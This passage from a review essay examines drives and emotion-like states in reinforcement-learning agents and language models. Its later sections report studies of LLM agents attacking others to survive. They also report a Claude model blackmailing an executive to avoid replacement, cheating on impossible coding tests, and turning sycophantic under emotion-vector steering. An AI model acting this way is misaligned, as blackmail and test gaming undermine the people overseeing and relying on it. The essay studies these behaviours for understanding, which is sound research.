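r(t+1) = β(D(t) − D(t+1)),

where β is a constant. D is about 0.05 when the possessor's energy is high and about 3 when it is low, so going from low to high earns about 2.94β. In some versions half of the partner's drive is added:

D = D_possessor + 0.5 × D_partner.

This is homeostatic coupling, and with it the possessor also earns about 1.47β by feeding a partner whose energy is low. Yoshida and Man compared four versions of the possessor, training each 20 times:

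| Does it observe the partner's energy? | Does the partner's drive count in its own? | What it learned |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | Rarely passes food |
| Yes | No | Rarely passes food |
| No | Yes | Passes food often, whether or not the partner needs it |
| Yes | Yes | Passes food more selectively, when the partner is low |

Only the two coupled versions kept both agents going for long.

The result was the same in two larger environments. In the first, the possessor moves along a row of five positions, with food at the right end and the partner stuck at the left, so the possessor has to carry the food across. Energy is now a number that falls by 0.003 per step and rises by 0.1 with each piece of food. The drive is the square of the energy's distance from zero, and the run ends if either agent's energy leaves the range from −1 to 1. In the second, both agents move around a field, and either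 can have an accident that leaves it unable to move until the other feeds it. Agents without coupling did not learn to help in either environment, even when they could observe the partner's energy.

The agents in these experiments could read each other's energy directly, which animals cannot do. In the extended version in *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (Yoshida and Man, 2025), each agent instead displays an "expression", five numbers that a fixed network, identical in both agents, computes from its energy. The possessor learns to work out its own energy from its own expression, which it can check against its actual energy, and then applies the same decoder to its partner's expression.

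In the row of five positions, runs lasted an average of 2,147 steps with coupling alone and more than 2,600 when the possessor also observed the partner. With observation alone, they lasted about 350. A partner that starts at zero and never eats leaves the permitted range after 333 steps, so these possessors can hardly have fed their partners. Coupling through an untrained decoder, which gives a poor estimate of the partner's energy, still extended runs to an average of 1,100 to 1,700 steps. Yoshida and Man had not expected this, and it did not happen in the simplest environment.

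### Why the uncoupled agents did not help

Yoshida and Man show from the rules of their simplest environment that passing food never reduces the possessor's own drive. The possessor's energy will be high if it eats, but may drop if it passes the food. Knowing that the partner is hungry doesn't change this.

The form of the reward also matters. Ignoring discounting, the rewards from a whole run add up to β(D(0) − D(T)), because the intermediate values of D cancel. A possessor that is well fed when its partner starves has already collected nearly all the reward it could get, so it loses almost nothing when the run ends. If Yoshida and Man had rewarded it a fixed amount for every step the run lasted, a purely selfish possessor would have had a reason to keep its partner alive. Even on the field, where a rescued partner could later help in return, an agent whose energy is already close to its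 target gains little from a longer run.

Yoshida and Man's experiments show that a learner needs some stake in its partner's condition if it gains nothing else from helping. Their conclusion that helping requires, at a minimum, "an internalized motivation for the well-being of others" is too general.

### A coupling that acts while the agent chooses

Yoshida and Man put the coupling into the reward that trains the agent. Sanyal (2026), in *Prosociality by Coupling, Not Mere Observation*, put it into the agent's decisions. Sanyal's controller is written by hand and does not learn. While it is choosing, it calculates

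coupled distress = own shortfall + λ × partner's shortfall,

where a shortfall is how far an agent's energy is below its target and λ is the strength of the coupling. The controller simulates the effects of its possible actions on its own internal variables, including ones that Sanyal calls valence and arousal, and chooses the actions with the best score. The names do not imply feelings, and Sanyal makes no claim that the agent has empathy or consciousness.

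In the simpler of two tasks, the agent has energy 0.55, its partner has 0.20, and there is one piece of food. The agent switches from eating the food to passing it when λ reaches about 0.91. These are the differences in score between passing and eating, so a positive total favours passing:

| Coupling | Valence | Arousal | Body-budget error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| λ = 0 | −0.500 | +0.150 | −0.050 | −0.400 |
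| λ = 0.95 | −0.100 | +0.208 | −0.031 | +0.077 |

Helping leaves the agent with less energy. It ends with 0.54 if it passes the food to its partner and 0.79 if it eats the food itself. The partner ends with 0.44 if it gets the food and 0.19 if it doesn't.

In the second task, the agent has to fetch food from one end of a corridor and carry it past a hazard to a partner at the other end. The coupled agent delivered the food at step 9 of 18. An agent that had access to its partner's energy but no coupling ate the food itself, as did an agent without access. Sanyal also made sure the partner's death would not end the agent's run, so the agent had no hidden incentive to keep the partner alive.

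Sanyal then tested three lesions to the controller. A sham lesion, which left the coupling intact, did not affect helping. Switching the coupling off eliminated helping in both tasks, as did sending the wrong partner energy through the channel. The planner and the available actions stayed the same throughout, so these results are good evidence that the coupling caused the helping.

Sanyal's experiment is weaker evidence that observation alone is not enough. Sanyal acknowledges that setting λ to zero removes the only way the partner's energy could affect the score, so the uncoupled agent could not have behaved differently. The score also includes −0.4λ times the partner's shortfall, because the "body-budget error", which has a weight of −0.4, is the coupled distress itself. This is hard to distinguish from a term for the partner's welfare, although Sanyal stresses that the score has no separate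 term for it.

Coupling was not always enough either. Sanyal varied λ from 0 to 1 in the corridor under three "metabolic loads", which set how much energy the agents used and how much they got from food. Under low load, the agent helped whenever λ was 0.25 or more. Under medium and high load, it did not help at any value tested.

### Relieving a drive without doing the task

The coupled agents could reduce their partner's drive only by feeding the partner. If an agent could relieve the drive with less effort, it might not help. Metoyer (2026) tested this kind of shortcut in *Satisfied, Not Solving*, using drives that concerned only the agent itself.

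The agent had to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. It had three needs that grew over time: to see new views, to pick things up and to open doors. It was rewarded for reaching the goal and for any reduction in the sum of the squares of these needs. Each need started at 0.5, so the sum of squares started at 0.75. The intermediate values cancel here too, so the agent could earn no more than 0.75 from the needs in any run. Metoyer gave some agents an extra action that reset all three needs to zero.

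The agents learned the task in 71 of 80 training runs without the reset action, but in only 2 of 80 with it. In all 200 layouts that Metoyer checked, some route to the goal earned more than any run that failed to reach it, so the agents did not fail because the reward favoured giving up. The best behaviour was to press reset once or twice and then go to the goal, but the agents did not learn it, and their choices stayed close to random. With a penalty of 0.1 for each press, the agents learned the task in every run.

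Metoyer's agents had no partners, but a coupled agent might likewise never learn to bring its partner food if it could block the signal of its partner's hunger.

### Social rewards in larger groups

Coupling is one way to make an agent's reward depend on how others are doing. Researchers have also tried this with larger groups in social dilemmas, where each agent has its own reward and what is best for each can be bad for the group. *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Learning* (Du, Leibo and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes these dilemmas from team problems, in which all agents receive the same reward.

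Wang, Hughes and colleagues (2019), in *Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior*, used two such games with five players. In Cleanup, apples grow only if someone leaves the orchard to clean a polluted river, and cleaning earns no reward. In Harvest, apples grow back only near other apples, so players who pick everything destroy the supply. Each agent learned from its own reward plus a social term, which a very small neural network calculated from the recent rewards of all five players. Artificial evolution set the parameters of this network and so shaped what the agents found rewarding.

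Agents without the social term collected no apples in Cleanup. When each agent had its own reward network and met others at random, the networks tended to become selfish as they evolved, and the agents did no better in Cleanup. Two changes solved the problem. One was to group agents with others that had recently been about as cooperative. The other was to give all five players the same reward network and select networks by the group's total return, while still selecting each agent's policy (the part that chooses actions) by that agent's own return.

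Grouping Wang and colleagues' cooperative agents together did not help if they had no social term in their reward. Nowak and May's cooperators, by contrast, survived just by having other cooperators as neighbours. The results probably differ because Wang and colleagues' agents learn during their lives. An agent rewarded only for its own apples can learn to leave the cleaning to others, however cooperative they are.

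Wang and colleagues gave their agents direct access to one another's rewards. *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose, 2026) removes that access. Each agent learns to predict its own reward from its observations and actions, then applies this prediction to another agent's observations and actions, in effect estimating what it would have earned in the other's place. The estimate goes into a social term, which may, for example, rise with the others' average outcome or penalise inequality.

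The clearest test is a game called Escape Room. In the five-agent version, three agents have to pull a lever at the same time, and each loses 1 point of reward for doing so. The door then opens, and each agent standing at it receives 10 points. The best possible total is 2 × 10 − 3 = 17. Agents without a social term never learned to pull the lever and received no reward. The best agents with self-referenced estimates reached 17, as did agents that could see the others' true rewards. The same three agents pulled the lever and lost reward in every episode.

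In Clean Up, a version of Wang and colleagues' river game, agents with access to true rewards and a benevolent social term collected the most apples, 1,530 per episode, but the poorest agent earned nothing and the two poorest did 96% of the cleaning. Agents that used self-referenced estimates and whose reward penalised inequality collected about 12% fewer apples but shared the apples and the work almost equally. The evidence from the third game, Commons Harvest, is less clear. Self-referenced agents earned twice the return of plain learners, but agents whose reward took no account of other agents scored highest on a measure that also counts equality.

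Mohamed and colleagues tried putting the social term either in the reward or in the rule that sets how strongly training reinforces each action. With the second option, the reward counts only the agent's own gains. Both could produce cooperation, so an agent can learn to help others from a selfish reward if the training procedure gives weight to their gains.

### Cooperation among agents trained on their own payoffs

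Cooperation in the repeated prisoner's dilemma may require neither of these. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) recounts that in early experiments, agents trained independently kept defecting, and that researchers were surprised in 2018 when agents with an explicit model of how their opponent learns rediscovered tit for tat.

*Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026) obtained cooperation without building in such a model. Its agents play games of 100 rounds. In each round, mutual cooperation gives each player 1 point and mutual defection gives 0. If only one player defects, the defector gets 2 and the cooperator gets −1. Each agent's reward is the points it receives itself. In training, an agent plays half its games against another learning agent and half against a fixed player. The fixed player cooperates according to five randomly chosen probabilities,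 one for the first round and one for each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. Nobody tells the agent which kind of partner it has.

Training adjusts the agent's network only between games, but the network has a memory, so its behaviour can change during a game. Weis and colleagues explain the cooperation in four steps and tested the first three separately:

1. Because the fixed players differ, an agent earns more if it works out its partner's habits from the first rounds and adapts to them. Agents trained against fixed players learned to do this within a single game.
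2. An agent that adapts is open to pressure. Weis and colleagues froze an adaptive agent and trained a new one against it. The new agent learned extortion, which means responding in such a way that its partner does best by cooperating while the extorter takes the larger share.
3. They then trained two extorters against each other. Each put pressure on the other to cooperate and each adapted to that pressure, so cooperation rose during their games. Training then strengthened the change.
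4. In the mixed population, all of this happens together. The fixed players keep adaptation worthwhile, adaptation leaves the learning agents open to pressure, and mutual pressure leads them to cooperate.

With these payoffs, suppose an extorter cooperates with probability 0.8 after mutual cooperation, 0.5 after it exploits its partner, 0.3 after its partner exploits it, and 0 after mutual defection. Over a long game, the partner averages 0 per round if it always defects and 0.43 if it always cooperates. The partner therefore does better by always cooperating, but the extorter then averages 1.29, more than the 1 it would get from mutual cooperation.

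If both players followed this rule, they would end up defecting permanently, because neither cooperates after mutual defection. The cooperation in the third step therefore depends on the agents continuing to adapt to each other, not on extortion alone.

Weis and colleagues checked this by removing the need to adapt. When they told the agents at the start of each game who their partner was, the agents learned to defect. The agents also defected when they trained only against another learner, without the fixed players.

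*Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation* (Morri, Abusitta and colleagues, 2026) shows that one responsive agent can be enough to produce cooperation. This agent learns only from its own reward, but when it evaluates an action, it adds the value that the outcome would have for it if the two players swapped places. It also learns a hostile policy, which subtracts that value, and it switches between the two policies depending on how its partner behaves. Agents trained with standard methods, which would otherwise end up defecting, learned to cooperate with it. These partners are a better example of cooperation without concern, because nothing in their training gives weight to anyone else's payoff. The responsive agent is not an example, since it does give weight to its partner's position.

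### When a stake in the partner is needed

Albarracin, Pae and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Modeling in Active Inference Agents for Perspective-Taking and Alignment*, varied concern for a partner and the ability to look ahead in the same kind of agent. The agent plays a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0. It predicts its partner's next move and scores each of its own moves as

(1 − λ) × own payoff + λ × partner's payoff,

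where λ is now its concern for the partner.

In the first comparison, the agents looked only one round ahead. Two agents with no concern never both cooperated in the same round, whether or not they learned to predict each other. When two agents with the same ability to predict had a concern of 0.6, both cooperated in 95% of rounds. This resembles Yoshida and Man's result that observing a partner was useless without coupling.

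This result follows from the payoffs. If the agent expects its partner to cooperate, it scores 3 by cooperating and 5(1 − λ) by defecting, so it cooperates only if λ is above 0.4. If it expects the partner to defect, it scores 5λ by cooperating and 1 by defecting, so it cooperates if λ is above 0.2. An agent with a concern of λ = 0.6 therefore cooperates whichever it expects. Against a partner that always defected, the agent predicted the defections almost perfectly but went on cooperating, and earned nothing while the partner earned 5 per round.

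Looking further ahead changed the result when the partner responded to the agent's moves. Albarracin and colleagues paired an agent with a concern of 0.3 with tit for tat. When the agent looked one round ahead, it cooperated 47% of the time. By the calculation above, it should defect whenever it expects cooperation and cooperate whenever it expects defection, so it should alternate. When it looked two rounds ahead, it cooperated 95% of the time. If it cooperates now and defects in the next round, it expects a total score of 3 + 3.5 = 6.5. If it defects now, it expects 5 at most. Because it makes a new plan every round, it keeps postponing the defection.

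By the same calculation, foresight alone should be enough to make an agent with no concern cooperate with a tit-for-tat partner, because it would expect 3 + 5 = 8 from cooperating first and at most 5 + 1 = 6 from defecting first. Foresight did not help against partners that hardly reacted to the agent's actions. When the agent played a partner with the same level of concern, looking further ahead slightly reduced cooperation at concern levels of 0.2 to 0.4 and made almost no difference at higher levels.

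The experiments seem consistent once we consider whether the partner can respond. In Yoshida and Man's simplest environment, the partner can't do anything in return for food, and in Escape Room, nothing makes up for the penalty for pulling the lever. In such cases, an agent that learns or plans by its own gains will not help unless something gives weight to the other's outcome. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a partner can reward cooperation and punish defection, so the agent's own gains can be enough. Weis and colleagues' failed variants show that they aren't always enough, because the agent also has to learn how its partner responds.

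### What remains of the motive after training

All the agents that learned in these experiments learned from a reward, but a trained agent need not represent the reward that shaped it. (Whether training gives a system goals of its own is a separate question, which also arises for language models.)

A good example is Yoshida and Man's possessor that was coupled to its partner but could not observe it. In the simplest environment, its network receives only its own energy level. Its partner's hunger shaped its training but can't affect what it does afterwards. A rule such as "eat when low, otherwise pass" would keep both agents fed most of the time. The possessor would pass food just as readily to a partner that was already full, although an observer might say that it cares about its partner.

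The possessor that also observed its partner does respond to its partner's hunger, but the partner's energy is outside the possessor, so this response could be as direct as that of Braitenberg's cart to a lamp. The possessor's own energy is a better candidate for a motivation. To test this, an experimenter could hold that input constant in the trained agent and see whether its choices still changed. Sanyal's lesions were a similar test and showed that a motive was active while the agent was choosing, though Sanyal had written that agent's controller by hand.

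The other trained agents differ in how much of their reward they have access to when they act. Wang and colleagues' agents receive their latest social reward as an input, so it could influence their next action. Mohamed and colleagues' agents act only on their own observations and don't need the social term in their reward after training.

Weis and colleagues trained two kinds of agent. The first simulates the next 15 rounds as it plays and favours moves with higher predicted payoffs, which is close to having an explicit goal. The second uses a network that chooses a move directly from the history of the game. Both learned to cooperate in the mixed population, although the second kind sometimes went back to defecting in the separate test with two extorters. Cooperation therefore did not require an agent to calculate its payoffs as it played.

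The second kind of agent may still have a motivation. Its memory changes during a game and affects whether it cooperates, but that memory could just be a record of how the partner has behaved. Weis and colleagues studied the agents' behaviour, not what their memories represent. The agents cooperated without a drive tied to their partner's welfare or a reward for helping, but it is unknown whether they had some other motivation.

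## Drives and emotion-like states in language models

Unlike the agents in those experiments, which learned from a reward written for a particular game, language models learn mostly from text, and nobody builds a need for food or company into them. A language model is a neural network that calculates from a text how likely each possible next token (a word or part of a word) is. In pretraining, developers adjust the network until it predicts huge amounts of mostly human writing well. In post-training, they adjust it further so that it writes the replies of a helpful assistant. To make an agent, a programmer puts the model in a loop. The model writes a command, such as a web search, a program carries it out and adds the result to the text, and the model continues from there. Such an agent can work for a long time without supervision, although no part of the loop corresponds to hunger.

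The model may still have learned something like a motive. Sofroniew and colleagues point out that a frustrated customer writes differently from a satisfied one, so a network that represents frustration can predict the customer's next words better. After post-training, the model writes as one character, the assistant. Developers cannot specify how the assistant should behave in every situation, so the model may draw on what it has learned about people. Sofroniew and colleagues compare the model to a method actor, whose beliefs about a character's emotions affect the performance.

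### Agents that avoid dying in a simulated world

Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, had language models control agents on a 30 by 30 grid, modelled on the well-known Sugarscape simulation. Each agent has a store of energy. Moving uses 2 units, staying put uses 1, reproducing uses 150, and reaching a food source adds 50. At every step, the simulator sends the model a text with the agent's energy, what is nearby and its notes from the last three steps, and the model replies with an action.

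The instructions state that an agent without energy will "die" and that agents can "attack and kill" others to take their energy, but include no command to survive.

In the best-known experiment, the instructions told each agent to go north and collect a treasure within 20 steps. In one version the way was safe. In the other it led through poison, and the instructions warned that an agent stepping on it would die soon. The table shows how often the agents complied:

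| Model | Safe route | Route through poison |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, GPT-4.1-mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku | 100% | 33% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 50% | 33% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100% | 83% |
| GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100% | 100% |

Compliance fell from 100% to 33% in only three of the eight models, and three others did not change. Every rate in the experiment is a multiple of one sixth, which suggests six trials per condition. If so, 33% means two trials out of six, and six trials are too few to say much about any single model. Across all eight models, though, compliance would have fallen from 45 of 48 trials to 31, so the poison very probably made a difference.

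But an agent that cared only about the treasure might also stop at the edge of the poison, because it could die before reaching the treasure. The three models that always complied moved an average of 6.7 cells north, compared with 12.7 to 14 on the safe route, so their agents probably died on the way. A better test would let the agent collect the treasure first and die afterwards. An agent that refused would then be giving up the treasure, and only a preference for staying alive would explain the refusal.

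Masumori and Ikegami also placed two agents side by side with 20 units of energy each and no food. GPT-4o attacked in 83% of trials and the two Gemini models in 50%, while the other five never attacked. Claude 3.5 Haiku shared its energy in 83% of trials. Adding the sentence "You are a player in a simulation game" cut GPT-4o's attacks to 17% and Gemini 2.5 Flash's to zero, but Gemini 2.5 Pro still attacked half the time.

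They take GPT-4o's change as a sign that its attacks had reflected a genuine survival instinct. This is hard to accept, since the extra sentence changed neither the agents' energy nor the consequences of running out. A drive that responds to an energy shortage should not depend much on whether someone calls the situation a game. More likely, the sentence changed what kind of story the model was continuing. That explanation also has a weakness, because stories about games contain plenty of killing, and no one could have used it to predict that attacks would fall.

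The evidence for a drive to reproduce is even weaker. Agents run by GPT-4o-mini reproduced without being told to, most of them when they had little more than the 150 units required. But the prompt offered reproduction as one of six actions and showed each agent a list of its descendants. Agents that chose among the six actions at random would also reproduce, often soon after reaching 150 units.

Masumori and Ikegami think models behave this way because they learn to predict human writing, which is full of reasoning about survival. If that is right, we don't need a drive to explain why an agent avoids poison. The model might have learned an internal state that works like a drive, or it might only have learned that characters in danger of dying usually retreat. Inferring an instinct from the retreat alone is the circular reasoning that Schultheiss and Wirth warn about.

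### What models report about their own motivation

For *Motivation in Large Language Models*, Nahum, Sklar and colleagues (2026) wrote 264 tasks with 1,305 sub-tasks, from explaining computer code to counting to a billion. They asked five models (Gemini 2.0 Flash, GPT-4o, GPT-4o Mini, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B) to rate from 0 to 100 how motivated they were to do each one. In separate sessions, the models chose between pairs of tasks or carried the tasks out, and another language model graded the answers.

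The ratings were far from random. When a model rated the same task twice, the two ratings correlated at 0.88 on average, and the category of the task accounted for 68% of the variation in ratings. They also predicted behaviour to some extent:

- **Choice.** When a model chose the same task from a pair on two occasions, it had rated that task about 12 points higher than the other, on average.
- **Performance.** Ratings correlated with the quality of the answers at 0.33 to 0.41, which means that they accounted for 11% to 17% of the variation.
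- **Effort.** The correlation was 0.31 to 0.44 for effort as judged by the grading model, and 0.18 to 0.30 for the length of the answer.

In each case the higher correlation comes from ratings that the model gave after the task, with its own answer in view.

These correlations compare different tasks, so features of the tasks could produce them. For example, no model can finish counting to a billion, so its answer will be poor. A model that has learned how people talk about tedious jobs will also give the task a low rating. The low rating and the poor answer would then occur together without any state of motivation linking them.

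Nahum and colleagues therefore added short messages before the tasks, some meant to motivate, for example by promising a $1,000 reward, and others to discourage. The encouraging messages raised the ratings, but their effects on effort and performance were mixed. If a single state determined both the ratings and the work, we would expect these messages to improve the work more reliably. The discouraging messages lowered the ratings and consistently made the work worse, but one of them told the model that there was "no point in trying hard", which an obedient assistant might well take as permission to do less.

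The comparison with people also supports the explanation from human text. Nahum and colleagues asked 162 people how motivated a typical human, or a typical AI system, would be to do 60 of the tasks. The models' ratings correlated at 0.47 with what people expected of humans and at 0.39 with what they expected of AI. People expected humans, but not AI systems, to be keen to volunteer at an animal shelter. The models' motivation ratings for this task were high, although a language model cannot physically do it.

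Nahum and colleagues conclude that language models behave as if they had motivation, without claiming anything about an internal state. Attributing goals to the models in this sense is reasonable, because asking a model how motivated it is helps predict what it will choose. But a message in the prompt changes the model's external situation, so a test for internal motivation has to keep the text the same and change something inside the network.

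### Turning emotion concepts into directions

Sofroniew and colleagues, who work at the AI company Anthropic, did this with its model Claude Sonnet 4.5. As the network reads, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers for each token, called its activity. Sofroniew and colleagues looked for patterns in this activity that correspond to particular emotions:

1. They listed 171 emotion words, such as "calm", "desperate" and "proud".
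2. For each word, the model wrote 12 stories on each of 100 topics, or 205,200 stories in all. The character had to feel the emotion, but the story could not name it.
3. They fed the stories back into the model and recorded the activity in a layer about two thirds of the way through, starting from the 50th token, by which point the emotion should be clear.
4. They averaged the activity over all the stories for one emotion and subtracted the average over all emotions. The result is that emotion's vector.
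5. They removed from each vector the main patterns that also appeared in emotionally neutral dialogues.

Suppose the activity consisted of two numbers, averaging (5, 1) for stories about desperation and (3, 2) for all stories. Subtracting the second average from the first would give a "desperate" vector of (2, −1). To measure how strongly a new text activates this vector, one multiplies the matching numbers and adds the results. Activity of (4, 1) scores 4 × 2 + 1 × (−1) = 7, and activity of (2, 3) scores 2 × 2 + 3 × (−1) = 1.

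The vectors respond to more than emotional words. In one test, a user wrote that they felt great after taking Tylenol and asked for help getting more. Raising the stated dose from 1,000 to 8,000 mg made the "terrified" vector more active in the later layers, although the rest of the cheerful message stayed the same.

In steering, the experimenter adds a multiple of a vector to the model's activity, or subtracts it, while the model is running, without changing the text the model reads. In the two-number example, adding the "desperate" vector to (2, 3) gives (4, 2). A strength of 0.05 means that the added vector is 5% of the typical length of the activity in the layer where it is added.

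### Effects on preferences and misconduct

To measure preferences, Sofroniew and colleagues had the model choose between 64 activities in every pair, in both orders. They turned the choices into Elo scores, the system used to rank chess players. Being trusted with something important scored 2,465, and helping to defraud elderly people scored 583. They then steered the model at a strength of 0.5 while it read half of the activities. The "blissful" vector raised the scores of those activities by 212 points on average, and the "hostile" vector lowered them by 303. An activity that had won half its comparisons against an equally ranked one would now win about 77% of them with "blissful" and 15% with "hostile". Across the 35 vectors tested, those that were more active on preferred activities without steering also tended to raise preference when added, with a correlation of 0.85. The model only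 stated its preferences and did not carry out the activities.

The experiments on misconduct involve actions, although in invented situations. In one, the model plays an email assistant at a company. It learns from the emails that another AI system will replace it, and that the executive in charge of the replacement is having an affair. These are the shares of trials in which it blackmailed him, with a steering strength of 0.05:

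| Vector | Subtracted | No steering | Added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Desperate | 0% | 22% | 72% |
| Calm | 66% | 22% | 0% |

Sofroniew and colleagues had to use an earlier version of the model for this because the final version too often shows awareness that the scenario is a test and never uses blackmail.

In the other main experiment, the model had to write programs to pass a set of tests, but no honest program could pass them all. It could admit this or cheat. As the strength of "desperate" rose from −0.1 to +0.1, the rate of cheating across seven tasks rose from about 5% to about 70%. Increasing "calm" lowered the rate from about 65% to about 10%. One task was to add up a list of numbers impossibly fast. The model steered towards "desperate" identified the test lists as evenly spaced and, after checking just ten of the numbers, used a shortcut that works only for such lists. Its written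 reasoning sounded composed throughout. When the experimenters subtracted "calm" instead, the model's output included text in capitals and a question about whether it was supposed to cheat.

In ordinary conversation, adding the vectors for "happy", "loving" or "calm" made the model agree too readily with users' mistaken beliefs, and subtracting them made it harsher.

These results are good evidence that the states cause behaviour, because the text was the same in each comparison and "desperate" and "calm" had opposite effects. Such a state is a motivation while it lasts and also qualifies as functional affect. It is not a drive, because the model does not keep any internal variable within bounds.

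An emotion-like state in a language model also differs from a rat's hunger because, outside an experiment, it depends only on the network's fixed weights and the text so far. The same text always produces the same state, and the closest equivalent to an empty stomach is the earlier part of the conversation. Sofroniew and colleagues found that the emotion vectors track whichever emotion is relevant to the next few words, and that the same vectors are used for the assistant, the user and characters in stories. They looked for a lasting emotional state specific to one speaker and found no convincing evidence of one. The model may not need to store a mood, because it can look back at earlier text.

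### Emotions, situations or concepts

Peiris (2026), in *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?*, suggests that the vectors may represent situations rather than emotions. People describe situations in emotional language, so a vector built from stories about desperation may also pick up the situation of someone running out of options. On this reading, the model completes the pattern that fits the situation, and the emotion is a by-product. Peiris draws on Anthropic's report on a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, which gives mixed evidence on whether negative emotion is dangerous. "Desperate" activity rose before the model cheated on impossible tasks. But in tests of destructive actions that an agent might take while working on a computer, vectors for positive emotions made the actions more common and vectors for negative emotions made them rarer.

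The conflict is smaller than it seems. In the blackmail experiment, adding the "happy" vector and adding the "sad" vector both reduced blackmail, so Sofroniew and colleagues had already concluded that whether an emotion is positive or negative does not decide the outcome. Peiris also finds it odd that vectors for hope and satisfaction became active as the model presented an incorrect proof, but people are often pleased with proofs that turn out to be wrong. Peiris does propose a good test, which is to measure the emotion vectors in episodes where the model concealed what it was doing, which Anthropic had analysed with other tools. If the vectors stay flat, something else is driving the concealment.

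Which reading is right matters little for the question of motivation, because a representation of "an agent with no options left" that makes blackmail more likely would be a motivation either way.

Goldenberg and Gross (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?*, object that the vectors represent concepts of emotions but do not function as emotions. Fear narrows a person's attention, speeds up decisions and prepares the body to act, and these changes last for a while. A language model performs the same fixed sequence of calculations for each token, however active the "afraid" vector is. They would accept that a model had emotions if its emotion-like states reorganised its attention, speed and responses for a sustained period. This is a fair objection to calling the states emotions, but Goldenberg and Gross go too far in saying that the states do not shift motivation. A change of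 200 or 300 points in what the model prefers is such a shift, even if a brief one.

*Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) raises the simplest objection. A model trained on human text will learn how fear, anger and joy relate to one another, and steering may work just because the model uses these concepts to predict text. Evidence that the model has emotions of its own would have to involve states that track its own history. Sofroniew and colleagues' transcripts contain a little evidence of this kind. The "desperate" vector became more active as the model's attempts at a program failed, and when the model noted that it had used 501,000 tokens of its budget with work still to do. But the vector also responded to an executive begging a colleague to keep his affair quiet, so it would probably have responded to any character in trouble.

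Work on other models supports the idea that the emotion concepts come from text. Hollowell (2026), in *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, repeated the extraction on Gemma 2 27B, a Google model not trained as an assistant. The main axis of the 171 vectors again ran from unpleasant to pleasant emotions. It correlated at 0.72 with human ratings of pleasantness, compared with 0.81 in Claude. A second axis, from low to high arousal, was too unstable for Hollowell to count as replicated. Much of the pattern was already present in the fixed numbers that represent each token before the network processes it, where the correlation for pleasantness was 0.48. Sofroniew and colleagues found that Claude's preferences were much the same before and after post-training, except that its preference for harmful tasks was weaker afterwards.

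Hollowell did not test whether the vectors affect behaviour, and evidence that they do is thinner outside Claude. *Gemotions*, a replication on the newer Gemma 4 31B, included the blackmail scenario, with 100 trials per condition. The model blackmailed in 82% of trials with "calm" added, 86% without steering, 89% with "desperate" added and 91% with "calm" subtracted. The order is as expected, but differences this small could be due to chance. *Reproducing Emotion Vector Part I* reports that steering in Llama 3.1 8B had the opposite of the intended effect. In *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (2026), steering worked as expected in all nine models, but the study measured how active the target emotion became, which is close to what steering changes directly. The most relevant support comes from *How Emotion Shapes the Behavior of LLMs and Agents* (Sun,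 Li and colleagues, 2026), which used a different steering method and found effects on reasoning, safety and multi-step tasks, though these effects did not always grow as the emotion was increased.

### Whether the behaviour needs these states

Emotion-like states affect what Claude Sonnet 4.5 does, but this doesn't show that its behaviour requires them. Subtracting "desperate" eliminated blackmail in one scenario, but subtracting "nervous" made blackmail more common, and the model then reasoned coolly and with few moral doubts. Moderate anger also increased blackmail, while strong anger led the model to reveal the affair to the whole company, which left it with nothing to threaten. Several states can therefore lead to the same misconduct, and Sofroniew and colleagues say that many other factors are presumably involved.

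The steering experiments also changed which action the model took but did not stop it from acting. With "calm" added, it still read its emails and wrote programs. To test whether autonomous work depends on these states, researchers could remove all 171 vectors from the network's activity at once and see whether the model still finished ordinary tasks. Even a failure would be hard to interpret, because the model also needs emotion concepts to understand what people write. For example, a model that could no longer tell an angry customer from a happy one would do badly in customer service regardless of its own motives.

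### A proposal for a lasting motivational layer

In *A Motivational Architecture for Conversational AGI*, Mikeda and Goertzel (2026) argue that most current agents lack an important component, a lasting record of what the agent needs. Any motivation these agents have is only implicit in the prompt or the training. Mikeda and Goertzel propose adding such a record, with needs suited to conversation, including competence, certainty, good relations with the user and staying within legitimate bounds. The agent would try to keep each need within a target range instead of satisfying it as much as possible, so it would not go on comforting someone who no longer wanted comfort.

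The further a need is from its target, the stronger the system's urge to act on it, and large gaps count for much more than small ones. The system processes each turn of the conversation in ten stages. It first estimates its needs, which set its general manner, such as how fast or how carefully it works. Because it interprets what the user has said only after this, the same remark can lead to different responses. It summarises its needs and manner before it acts, and evaluates how things went afterwards. The summary is called a "feeling" and the evaluation an "emotion", both in a functional sense.

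The system chooses between possible actions, including staying silent, by scoring each one against each goal. Suppose an action rates 0.9 and 0.4 on the two considerations that matter for a goal. The system takes their geometric mean, √(0.9 × 0.4) = 0.6, so a high rating on one cannot fully make up for a low rating on the other. A strong objection can almost rule an action out. If the action raises a safety concern rated at 0.9, the system multiplies the score by 1 − 0.9, which reduces it to 0.06. The system also combines this slow evaluation with a fast one that favours the most pressing need, and gives the fast one more weight in urgent situations.

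Mikeda and Goertzel's account of present agents fits the finding that Claude's emotion vectors track the current passage, not a lasting state. But an agent without a layer that maintains such a state does not necessarily need one. In their example, a research assistant asks what the user means before searching the literature, and a language model can do this when given a one-line instruction. Their paper describes a design, not a working system, so it contains no evidence that the layer would improve anything.

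If someone built this layer, it would contain drives in the strict sense, and they would persist from one conversation to the next. Because the layer would be separate from the language model, it would be easy to test. An experimenter could freeze the needs at their targets, leave the model and its tools unchanged, and compare how long and how well the two versions worked unattended.

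## How far findings from simple systems carry over to machines that learn

A glider, a copying loop and a player that imitates its neighbours all act without an explicit goal, but we cannot infer from this that learning machines do too. Although a neural network also repeats a fixed calculation many times, rules without goals can produce patterns with goals, and training can build a goal into a system. The simple models also leave out the conditions under which motives are supposed to matter most.

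### What a goal-free rule allows

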